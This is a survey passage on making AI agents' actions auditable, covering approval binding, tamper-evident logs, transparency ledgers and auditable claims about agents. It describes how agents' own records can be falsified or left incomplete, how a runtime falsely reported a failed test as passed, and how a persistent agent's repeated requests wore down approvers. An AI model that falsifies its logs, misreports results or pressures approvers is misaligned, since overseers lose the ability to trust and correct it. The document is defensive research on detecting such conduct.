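Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated a limit on approving actions in advance. They prepared 38 pairs of executions with identical requests, where one execution in each pair had a hidden side effect. An approver who sees only the request has to treat both the same way, even with a better model or a clearer approval card, so approving $n$ clean executions means also approving the $n$ executions paired with them. GPT-5.6 Sol approved eight pairs and withheld approval from the other 30.

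A system can't hold back an email or a payment to another company for inspection in this way. For outside services, EffectMatch can only check the result afterwards, record any mismatch and stop the steps that depend on it. In tests with GitHub, it detected all 40 cases in which the researchers had changed a title, but the changed titles stayed in place. If Dana's email went to the wrong person, the company could at best find out quickly, so the approval has to be right before an action that nobody can reverse.

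### Understanding and judgment

Binding ties an approval to an action, but it can't show that the approver understood the action. The European rule requires the bank to make the payer "aware" of the amount and payee, yet software can only display them. A careful reader and someone who taps "Approve" out of habit produce equally valid signatures. A log could store the card as displayed and the time the person took to answer. An approval one second after a long card appeared would be a reason to doubt that the person read it, although a long delay wouldn't prove that they did.

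People are more likely to approve out of habit when requests are frequent. In the audit, Kodathala and colleagues could test seven approval mechanisms for a limit on the number of requests, and none had one. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even so, an agent that kept asking got an unwanted action through in 45% to 60% of the simulated attempts. Letting users allow similar actions in advance reduces the number of requests, but each mistake can do more harm. For a simulated user who often approved without reading, that option raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%.

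A person can also understand the card and still make a bad decision. Suppose a clerk approves a payment for a convincing but fake invoice. The card shows the correct amount and account, the digest matches, and the money goes to the account shown. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their browser, which does not warn about a recipient just because someone tricked the user into naming it in the instructions. To catch such mistakes, the approver needs information from outside the call, such as the purchase order or the account the supplier used last time. ASU's card provides a little of this information by warning the user when a recipient is new.

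## Tamper-evident logs and transparency ledgers

An auditor usually compares an agent's tool calls, approvals and results weeks after the event, and the agent's operator holds the records until then. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who has kept a small piece of earlier evidence, sometimes only 32 bytes, detect whether the operator has changed the records, though it doesn't prevent the change.

### Hash chains

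In a hash chain, the digest of each entry also covers the digest of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the canonical form of entry $i$, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the office agent's log has four entries:

| Entry | Action | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read `q3-report.pdf` | $h_1 = H(e_1, h_0)$ |
| 2 | Email the report to `dana@example.com` | $h_2 = H(e_2, h_1)$ |
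| 3 | Create a calendar event | $h_3 = H(e_3, h_2)$ |
| 4 | Delete `q3-draft.pdf` | $h_4 = H(e_4, h_3)$ |

If someone changes the recipient in entry 2, the entry no longer matches $h_2$, and a program that checks the chain reports the mismatch. They could also recompute $h_2$, $h_3$ and $h_4$, which takes no secret key, so that the chain passes the check. But $h_4$ would then be different, so an auditor who had recorded the original could detect the change. Signing each entry would prevent anyone without the signing key from doing this, but not the operator, who normally has it.

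Deleting entry 4 is easier. The other three entries still form a correct chain ending in $h_3$, and nothing in them shows that the agent ever deleted a draft. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, describes this as a general limit of chains that rely on nothing outside themselves. To detect the deletion, an auditor needs at least a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's identity, number of records and latest digest. Someone other than the log's operator has to keep the checkpoint.

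Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking digests in 1991 for a service that dated documents, so that even the service could not backdate one. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed audit logs for machines that an intruder might later take over. Their method protects entries written before the break-in but not later ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for the Agent Flight Recorder.

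To prove that an old entry belongs to a chain with a known latest digest, the operator has to supply data for every entry in between, which is a lot of data if the chain is long. Crosby and Wallach (2009) avoided this in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* by using a tree.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets a proof skip most of the log. A program computes the digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one digest, the root, remains. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

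```
                   root
             /              \
        d1234                d5678
       /     \              /     \
    d12       d34        d56       d78
   /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
  d1   d2   d3   d4    d5   d6   d7   d8
```

Changing an entry changes every digest above it, including the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three digests: $d_4$, $d_{12}$ and $d_{5678}$. The auditor computes $d_3$ from the entry and works upwards:

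$$d_{34} = H(d_3, d_4), \quad d_{1234} = H(d_{12}, d_{34}), \quad \text{root} = H(d_{1234}, d_{5678})$$

If the result equals the root the auditor already trusts, entry 3 is in the log at that position. This is an inclusion proof, and the auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries to check it.

Each additional digest doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. A proof for a log with about a million ($2^{20}$) entries therefore needs twenty digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

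The tree also needs rules to prevent different lists of entries from having the same root. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of an entry and a 1 in front of a pair of digests before hashing them. Without these labels, someone could present the bytes of $d_3$ and $d_4$ as a single log entry. Another collision can occur when the number of entries isn't a power of two. Bindschaedler and colleagues' program pads the tree by duplicating the last leaf, so a log of three entries has the same root as one that repeats the third entry. Their records have sequence numbers, so a verifier that checks them would detect the repetition. Signing the number of entries along with the root also removes the ambiguity.

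### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof is checked against one root, but the root changes whenever the log grows. A dishonest operator could remove an old entry, build a new tree, and give correct inclusion proofs for every remaining entry. A consistency proof shows that a later tree contains all the entries of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose an auditor has the root from when the log held three entries, and the log now holds eight. In the layout that public certificate logs use, the operator sends four digests: $d_{12}$, $d_3$, $d_4$ and $d_{5678}$. The auditor computes both roots from them:

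$$\text{old root} = H(d_{12}, d_3)$$

$$\text{new root} = H(H(d_{12}, H(d_3, d_4)),\ d_{5678})$$

If both match, the first three entries are the same in the two trees, because $d_{12}$ and $d_3$ appear in both calculations. The auditor can then keep only the new root.

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on system messages from 13 university servers, repeated to make a log of 80 million events. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs were larger than the digests for one entry alone because they also included a path to the newest entry and data for searching.

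On one processor core, the program added 1,750 events per second and signed a new root after each. The servers had produced about ten events per second. Signing used 83% of the processor time, and without it the program could handle 10,500 events per second. The slowest job was proving the presence of old events that were no longer in memory. The program produced 32 of these proofs per second, compared with 8,600 for recent events. The tree took up nearly as much disk space as the messages themselves.

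Current software runs at similar or higher rates. transparency.dev reports that test logs running TesseraCT, a program for certificate logs, accepted up to 1,700 submissions per second in Google's cloud, and that a local installation reached 10,000. An agent that pauses for seconds between actions would need a tiny fraction of this capacity.

These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor and point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a root can change the entries under it.

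### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas is Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs for website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that links a website's name to its public key, so a browser can check that it has reached the real site. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates for almost any website. If one of them makes a mistake or is hacked, an attacker may get a valid certificate for somebody else's site.

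Under Certificate Transparency (CT), certificate authorities submit certificates to logs that anyone can read. A bank can watch the logs for certificates with its name that it never requested. This gives the bank a good chance of finding a bad certificate quickly, though CT can't prevent one from being issued.

At regular intervals, the log's operator signs a checkpoint with the number of entries and the root of the tree. If the office agent's log used a common text format for checkpoints, one might look like this:

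```
audit.example.com/office-agent
8
<root digest>

— audit.example.com <signature of the log's operator>
— witness.example.net <signature of an outside witness>
```

A checkpoint commits the operator to everything in the log so far, because any later checkpoint has to come with a consistency proof.

### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest operator can still show different logs to different readers, which is called a split view, or equivocation. For example, a company could show its customer a log recording that the agent deleted the customer's file, and show a regulator a log without that entry. Both logs are valid trees with valid signatures, and all the proofs each reader receives are correct, so the readers can detect the split view only by comparing checkpoints.

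The customer and the regulator could exchange checkpoints directly, but they may not know about each other. A witness, an outside party that signs checkpoints, does the comparison for them. For each log, it keeps the latest checkpoint it has verified. When the operator presents a new checkpoint, the witness requires a consistency proof between the old one and the new one, and signs the new one only if the proof is correct. It doesn't need to read or store the entries, so one small server can act as a witness for many logs.

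Readers then accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed. If there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $k$ signatures, two conflicting checkpoints can both pass only if at least

$$2k - n$$

witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, at least one witness would have to break the rules. Requiring four would raise the number to three, but the log would stop producing acceptable checkpoints if two witnesses were offline.

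The customer and the regulator must rely on the same witnesses, or on sets that overlap enough. If their witnesses are entirely different, the operator can show a different tree to each group. Witnesses also don't check whether the entries are legitimate, so a log with every witness's signature may still be full of fraudulent certificates, and someone has to read the entries to find them.

### The Yeti 2022 failure

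On June 30, 2021, Google's monitoring found an error in Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. The cause was a single wrong digest at entry 65,562,066. On the Certificate Transparency policy mailing list, a contributor who signed as Andrew compared the digest in the tree with the correct one. In base64, one began `ti69` and the other `ty69`, a difference of one bit. He thought a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray, was more likely than a software bug.

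The stored certificate was intact, but the tree contained the wrong digest for it, and the operator had already signed checkpoints covering that digest. Correcting the digest would have made the tree inconsistent with those checkpoints. The only other repair was to find data whose SHA-256 digest was the damaged value, which nobody knows how to do. An earlier log, Nimbus 2018, was easier to repair because its signed tree was right and the operator only had to correct the entries it was sending to readers.

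O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would stop counting new entries in the log from July 21. He wrote that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault. Existing certificates continued to work if they also had a timestamp from a log still in service. According to *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), web users and website operators should likewise see no effect.

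This is reassuring for the web, where each certificate is in several logs. A company with only one log of its agents' actions would be worse off. It could still show an investigator the original entry, but the log would have a permanent mismatch that outsiders couldn't easily distinguish from tampering. The company could reduce the risk by keeping a second copy of the log, computing the root separately from each, and signing only if the two roots match.

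Logs still fail. Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire another DigiCert log after unrecoverable errors.

### Certificate Transparency in 2026

CT logs have recently changed how they store and publish their trees. Under the original 2013 design, a log could respond to a new certificate with a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Aas (2025) reports in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that important logs had repeatedly missed this deadline. The logs were also expensive. Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, kept its logs in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each, and its annual cloud bill for them was approaching seven figures.

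Newer logs publish the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each holding up to 256 digests or certificates. Any web server can deliver these files, and readers can compute the proofs from them. Let's Encrypt's new logs collect submissions into batches and add them to the tree before returning a timestamp, so readers no longer rely on a promise to add the certificate later. The timestamp includes the certificate's position in the log. Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its old logs on February 28, 2026.

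Chrome moved to the new design in stages. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept the newer logs from March 2025 for certificates that were also in at least one older log. New entries had to be readable within a minute. By November, Chrome accepted newer logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping the requirement for an older log.

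Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* no longer includes that requirement. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators, which makes it harder for one company to hide a certificate. Chrome stops enforcing the policy if its list of logs hasn't been updated for 70 days, because it might otherwise reject certificates from logs missing from its list.

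Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a plan to build logging into the certificates themselves. Quantum-resistant signatures are large and would slow connections. With the planned Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority signs one root for potentially millions of certificates, and each website sends the browser a short inclusion proof. An authority couldn't issue a valid certificate without putting it in a public tree. Google intends to start the first public trees in early 2027 and, later that year, to set up a separate program for the authorities that issue these certificates.

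An agent system could use the same approach for permissions. If an executor accepted a permission only with an inclusion proof under a witnessed checkpoint, a guard couldn't authorize an action without recording the permission first. The agent would have to wait for a checkpoint before each action, so this would be practical mainly for rare, serious actions such as large payments.

### SCITT: a ledger for signed statements

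Certificate logs accept only certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, RFC 9943, 2026) generalizes the design to signed statements of any kind. The RFC is on the internet standards track, and its architecture is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. Its examples concern software, such as a list of a product's components or the result of a security test, but the format doesn't depend on the content.

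If the office agent's gateway used SCITT to record Dana's email, it would work like this:

1. The gateway writes a record of the email and signs it. The result is a signed statement, which identifies both the gateway and the thing it describes.
2. A client program submits the statement to a transparency service, which runs the ledger. The service verifies the gateway's signature.
3. The service applies its registration policy. For example, the policy might accept records only from the company's approved gateways.
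4. The service adds the statement to its ledger.
5. It returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the ledger.

The example receipt in the RFC comes from a ledger with eight entries and contains three digests, like the inclusion proof above. Anyone with the service's public key can verify a receipt without contacting the service. A company that doesn't want to rely on one service can register the same statement with several and attach all the receipts.

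The service must also record its own registration policy on the ledger and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat each check under the policy in force at the time. This would help with disputes over old records, since a company couldn't quietly loosen its rules and claim they had always been that way.

A statement may also have an unsigned section, where people can attach receipts later. The service must empty this section before adding the statement to the ledger, so unsigned comments can't become part of the permanent record. Readers still have to be careful with the copy they receive, because its unsigned section may contain anything.

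Like a signature, registration doesn't show that a record is true, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge. The order of statements on the ledger may also differ from the order in which the gateway signed them. An approval that appears on the ledger after the email it authorized may have arrived late. When the order matters, the later record should include the digest of the earlier event, so that the email's record refers directly to its approval.

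SCITT doesn't require a company to register every action separately. As Sahu suggests for agents' records, the company can keep its own hash chain and register only the latest digest from time to time. This costs less and reveals less, but the company could still rewrite any entries added since the last registration.

### The Agent Flight Recorder's three layers

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined a hash chain, a tree and outside copies in the Agent Flight Recorder. The recorder stores each event's full content separately from a short event record, which contains the content's digest, a sequence number, the tool's name and the time. The event records form the hash chain.

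After a set number of events, 100 in most of the tests, the recorder closes a batch and builds a Merkle tree over it. It then links the tree's root to the previous batch. If $M_t$ is the root of batch $t$, the batch's final digest is

$$R_t = H(M_t \mathbin{\|} R_{t-1})$$

An auditor can therefore check one event with a short proof and detect a missing batch. For the third layer, the recorder publishes $R_t$ on a blockchain.

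To test the layers, Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how often the verifier detected each kind of change:

| Change | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
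| Show a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect changes to the last event, for the same reason that nobody could detect the deletion of entry 4 above. The trees detected these changes because the verifier had the digests from when the recorder closed the batch. That assumption may not hold if an intruder controls the machine, since the intruder could rebuild the chain, the trees and the roots together. Only a root stored elsewhere would then expose the change, so the 100% in the third column depends on where the verifier gets its digests.

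The recorder took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for ordinary JSON logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch, which required preparing and signing a blockchain transaction. A live system could do this in the background. Most of the events were synthetic, though a test with 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern. The recorder's delays are small compared with CATP's, but CATP also checks a policy and forces each record to disk before the action runs.

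### Anchoring in a blockchain

Anchoring means publishing a log's latest digest somewhere the operator can't change it. Crosby and Wallach mention printing it in a newspaper. A public blockchain is a modern alternative. Many independent computers maintain this shared ledger, so no single company can remove an old entry.

The flight recorder sends each batch's digest to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with the digest of the previous batch, the sender's identity and the time. None of the log's content goes on the chain. If the operator later shows someone a different version of the log, its digests won't match the published ones.

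The cost depends on how often the recorder publishes. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and estimated the fees for 100,000 events from assumed prices. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a layer-2 network, a cheaper system built on top of it:

| Events per batch | Time between anchors, at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
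|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An intruder can rewrite any events that the recorder hasn't yet anchored, so the time between anchors matters. On a layer-2 network, even an anchor every ten seconds would cost less than most companies spend on storing logs. But many of these networks depend on a single computer to order transactions, and an outage there could delay the anchors while the agent keeps working, leaving more events unprotected.

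Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worth using when two organizations are in a dispute and never agreed on a neutral party to keep their records. Both can check the chain without trusting each other, but they still have to know which sender and which program on the blockchain belong to the operator. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could publish two logs under two identities. The operator also has to hand over the events and their proofs, because nobody can tell from a digest alone what the agent did.

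Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the organizations can agree in advance, but they didn't build or measure either one. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company that only wants to protect its internal records.

### Deleting personal data

A log that nobody can change conflicts with people's rights over their personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organization to erase data about them, subject to exceptions. Suppose Dana leaves the company and asks it to erase her data. Her address is in entry 2 of the agent's log, and removing it would break the chain from that point on.

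The usual remedy is to log a digest of personal data instead of the data itself. Sahu advises recording identifiers, digests, counts and decisions, but not prompts, message bodies, file contents or personal data. These records may remain in use for years and pass to outside auditors, so anything sensitive in them can spread further than it would from an ordinary log. A company can instead store an address in a separate database and put only its digest in the log. An auditor can check the address against the digest until the company deletes the address, and the deletion leaves the chain intact.

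A plain digest of an email address gives little privacy, though. Anyone with a list of the company's staff can compute the digest of each address and see which one matches. Adding a long random value $s$ prevents this:

$$d = H(s, \texttt{dana@example.com})$$

The company stores $s$ with the address and deletes both together. Nobody can then test guesses against $d$. A separate random value for each entry also prevents readers from seeing that two entries concern the same person.

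The flight recorder can encrypt the content of each event with its own key, so the operator can reveal three events to an auditor without revealing the rest. Destroying a key should make the event unreadable, but the keys depend on one another. The recorder derives each batch's key from a master secret and each event's key from the batch's key:

$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, i)$$

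HKDF is a standard key-derivation function that always returns the same key from the same inputs, so an operator who still has $K_t$ can regenerate $k_{t,i}$ after deleting it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy or replace the batch's key material. By the same reasoning, the operator must also destroy the master secret, because it can regenerate $K_t$. Using an independent random key for each event would make deletion simpler but would require storing many more keys.

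Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether any of this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps the data, and on whether someone could link the remaining details to a person. Their event records leave the tool's name and the time unencrypted. If only one employee was working at 2 a.m., the time alone might identify that person.

Crosby and Wallach designed a way to delete entries from a tamper-evident log. Each entry has labels, such as "keep" or the name of the server it came from, and the log's tree combines these labels up to the root. The operator can replace a group of unwanted entries with one digest and its combined label, which proves that none of the deleted entries was marked "keep". In one test, they deleted every entry except those from a single server and reduced the tree to 2.3% of its size. The operator can no longer produce proofs that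 depend on the deleted parts, so auditors have to finish any checks that need those parts before the deletion. The method also relies on correct labels, because the operator can delete an important entry that nobody marked "keep" and still produce a valid proof.

Sensitive information is harder to remove from a public log, since anyone may have copied it. The name on a website certificate can reveal an unannounced product or an internal system. On June 1, 2026, DigiCert stopped letting customers keep their certificates out of the public logs. A company that logs agent actions can avoid this problem by keeping the entries private and giving witnesses only checkpoints and consistency proofs, which consist of digests. Outsiders then can't look for suspicious actions themselves and depend on the company to release the entries when something goes wrong.

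## What an intact log leaves unproved

Suppose the office agent's log passes every check. The signatures are valid, the chain is unbroken, and outside witnesses have signed the checkpoints. An auditor then knows that nobody has changed the entries since a program wrote them, a property called integrity. The log would still lack completeness if the agent sent a second email that was never recorded. The entry for Dana's email may also be false, if the message went to someone else.

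*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the integrity of a log on a four-step scale, from no protection to signed entries. A log with the top grade can still be useless to an auditor if it records that an agent queried a database but omits the query. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can determine from that log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds.

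### What a claim must name

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, apply this reasoning to the statements companies make about their agents. The example is a firm that says "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this until the firm specifies four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
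- the rule for reaching a verdict

The firm has to settle all four before anyone reads the records. The idea comes from assurance engagements, in which an auditor checks a statement against set criteria. Before accepting an engagement, the auditor asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained.

Rewritten this way, the firm's claim is that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires the firm's authorization server to issue a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower than the old one, since it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. A customer should compare the two claims, because a firm could make almost any promise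 true by narrowing it enough.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that even one email broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records include every email in scope and that each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

### The March emails

Three parties write the records in this case, which Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery and computes each attachment's digest itself. The auditor meets five states of the evidence:

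| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | Claim undecidable |
| Email `tx-19`: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment | This email met the policy |
| Email `tx-23`: delivered, with a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | Claim contradicted |
| Email `tx-31`: no grant named, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable |
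| A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The fourth email undecidable |

The configuration doesn't record what the agent sent, so it can't settle anything about March. For `tx-19`, the server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and digest. These entries are good evidence about that email, but the claim covers every email.

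The email `tx-23` went to a press address, and P-7 requires a grant for it. The agent's log contains only a confirmation under a user's name, which the agent's own interface wrote. The server's log has no grant for this email. If that log is complete for the period when someone could have issued one, the email broke the policy and the whole claim fails.

No surviving record shows a grant for `tx-31` either, but the verdict differs because the server's log for that hour, which might have recorded one, was lost in a storage migration. Judging such cases differently is fair to an honest firm but could reward a dishonest one for losing records. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the loss as a separate fault and leave open who should bear the uncertainty. A customer could settle that in advance with a contract that treats an undecidable claim as a broken promise.

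In the last state, the agent's log is signed and passes its checks, but the gateway delivered an email that the log doesn't contain. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor could tell which of these happened if the gateway had recorded which program submitted the message.

### Why a firm's own records can't prove its claim

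Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound rule can return "supported" from the audited party's records alone. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record what passes through them. It can't alter or forge their records.
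- When an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A record described as complete contains every event of its kind in the period.

A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be two possible histories of March, $R(w)$ the records the rule reads in history $w$, and $V$ its verdict. The rule has nothing else to go on, so

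$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \implies V(R(w_1)) = V(R(w_2))$$

If the claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$, the only sound verdict is "undecidable", because either other verdict would be wrong in one of the histories.

Suppose a rule reads only the firm's own records and returns "supported". If the claim is false, the rule has made an error. If the claim is true, imagine a second history that is identical except that the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of the log. The firm's records are the same in both histories, so the rule again returns "supported", which is now wrong. Hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders can't reveal the missing email, because it never entered the log they protect. The same argument applies to approvals recorded only by the agent's software, with a second history in which the software recorded the same approvals but nobody gave them.

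The claim that every email had a grant is much easier to contradict than to support. One email without a grant contradicts it, provided the grant log is complete. To support it, the auditor needs independent records that would have exposed any violation, such as the log of a gateway that no email can bypass.

The proof is short and, given its assumptions, hard to dispute, but it concerns certainty. Professional auditors work with samples and tolerate small errors, so a firm's own log can still be useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues set both practices aside. Their assumption that the firm never invents an action is also generous. Dropping it wouldn't make support any easier to establish, but it would weaken some contradictions. For `tx-23`, the gateway shows that someone sent the email, but only the agent's own entry ties it to the agent.

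### A log kept outside the agent's software

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what difference an independent log writer makes. They had a coding agent's runtime hash-chain its own record and made it falsify that record in 28 runs. In 14 runs the record omitted a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it included a passage the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a log kept outside the runtime exposed the false record each time.

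The chain worked as designed, since these entries were wrong from the start. A record can also be faulty without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research program, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several together, it refuses them all, asks again, and saves neither the calls nor its refusal. It also drops calls with arguments it doesn't accept. In 28 ordinary runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved record. The agent didn't carry out most of the missing calls, so the harm is limited, but the record looks complete and would mislead an auditor about what the model had tried to do.

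Dai and colleagues also had a language model inspect the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. Thirteen kept no audit log of the kind the researchers were looking for, and three kept an append-only log that the runtime wrote itself. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found none that met the standard.

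Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of 115 altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

The outside log, which they call a ledger, sits where the runtime has to pass. It records every message between the runtime and the model, and every process started and file changed on the machine. If $L$ is the set of messages in the ledger and $R$ the set in the runtime's record, then

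$$\text{left out} = L \setminus R, \qquad \text{added or changed} = R \setminus L$$

where $L \setminus R$ means everything in $L$ that isn't in $R$. In the best test, Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before any of the runs took place. The two comparisons found 64 of 66 alterations. The search for added material raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered records, and the search for missing material flagged 15 of them, all because of SWE-agent's dropped calls. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions, some of them after reading those records. The later result is therefore the more trustworthy one.

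The ledger depends on an honest operator, because the operator could rewrite it. The model provider's stored copies of the model calls can serve as a check. For the 84 runs, the copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly. With two other runtimes, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

Two matching records can also both be false. In another experiment, the runtime reported to the model that a failed software test had passed and wrote the same thing in its record, so the ledger's copy of the conversation was also false. The ledger had separately recorded the exit code, a number that a process returns to signal success or failure, and this revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed. However, an exit code shows only that a program reported failure, not what it printed.

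### Receipts signed by the receiving service

The ledger covers a machine that the operator controls, but an office agent's emails and payments take effect elsewhere. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt. For Dana's email, that would be the mail service. The design, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token, which contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent can't substitute another key.
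2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the canonicalized input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and submits it to a public transparency log.
4. The owner searches the log for the token's digest, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

A compromised agent can't forge these receipts because it doesn't have the service's key. Creating one on a laptop took only about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to reach a public log, and each signed receipt occupied 467 bytes. But a receipt contains only digests of the input and output, so the owner can't use it to learn who received the email without having a copy of the original request and canonicalizing it by the service's rules.

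The owner still has to trust the service, which could sign a false receipt or help the operator hide an action. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action. That would help more with a purchase, which may involve a shop and a bank, than with an email that passes through one provider. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt.

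The owner may not get every receipt, even from the public log. An operator who returns ten receipts out of twenty can supply a valid inclusion proof for each of the ten. The owner could download the whole log, use several logs, or ask the operator to sign a statement that the results are complete. Sello's first version does not guarantee completeness. The larger obstacle is that no service issues these receipts, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to.

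### Evidence about the machine

A signature identifies the key that signed a record, but the software using the key may have been altered. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, uses remote attestation to address this. The method relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement $m$, usually the digest of a program, the chip replaces the register's value $p$:

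$$p_{\text{new}} = H(p_{\text{old}} \mathbin{\|} m)$$

At a verifier's request, the chip signs a digest of its registers, and the verifier compares that digest with the expected value. Sokolov also adds the digest of the agent's reported outcome to a register. If someone later substitutes a different outcome, it won't match the registers. In the test, the open-source verifier Veraison accepted the original and rejected both a substituted outcome and a damaged signature.

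Sokolov's demonstration illustrates the mechanism but shows little about a real agent. The chip was emulated in software, and the supposed measurements of the machine's software were digests of labels such as "firmware-v1". Sokolov also gave the verifier the expected value beforehand, including the digest of the right outcome. Nobody knows a working agent's outcomes in advance, so some trusted party would have to supply that digest from another record. The chip also signs whatever the software measures, even if it is a false report.

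The study also found a flaw in Veraison. A verifier sends a new random value with each request, and the chip includes it in the signed answer, which should prevent anyone from presenting an old answer as a current one. Veraison's two TPM schemes never compared the signed value with the one sent. Sokolov repaired one of the schemes by passing the signed value to the verifier's policy and adding a rule that compares it with the value in the current request. The project has since approved a change that passes the signed value along but doesn't include the rule, so users have to add the comparison themselves.

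### Lists that expose missing records

An auditor who knows which records should exist can notice that one is missing. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, apply this to agent evaluations, where a researcher might hide unfavourable runs. Before a simulated hotel sale involving buyers and seller agents, they signed a list of all 30 planned runs, had its digest publicly timestamped, and issued a numbered ticket for each run. Every run had to end with a signed receipt, even if the sale failed.

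They then removed the last receipt. The other 29 still formed a valid hash chain, but the verifier compared them with the list and reported that it could not confirm coverage. It also no longer approved the overall results, but it kept a finding about whether the two test conditions had followed the same procedure.

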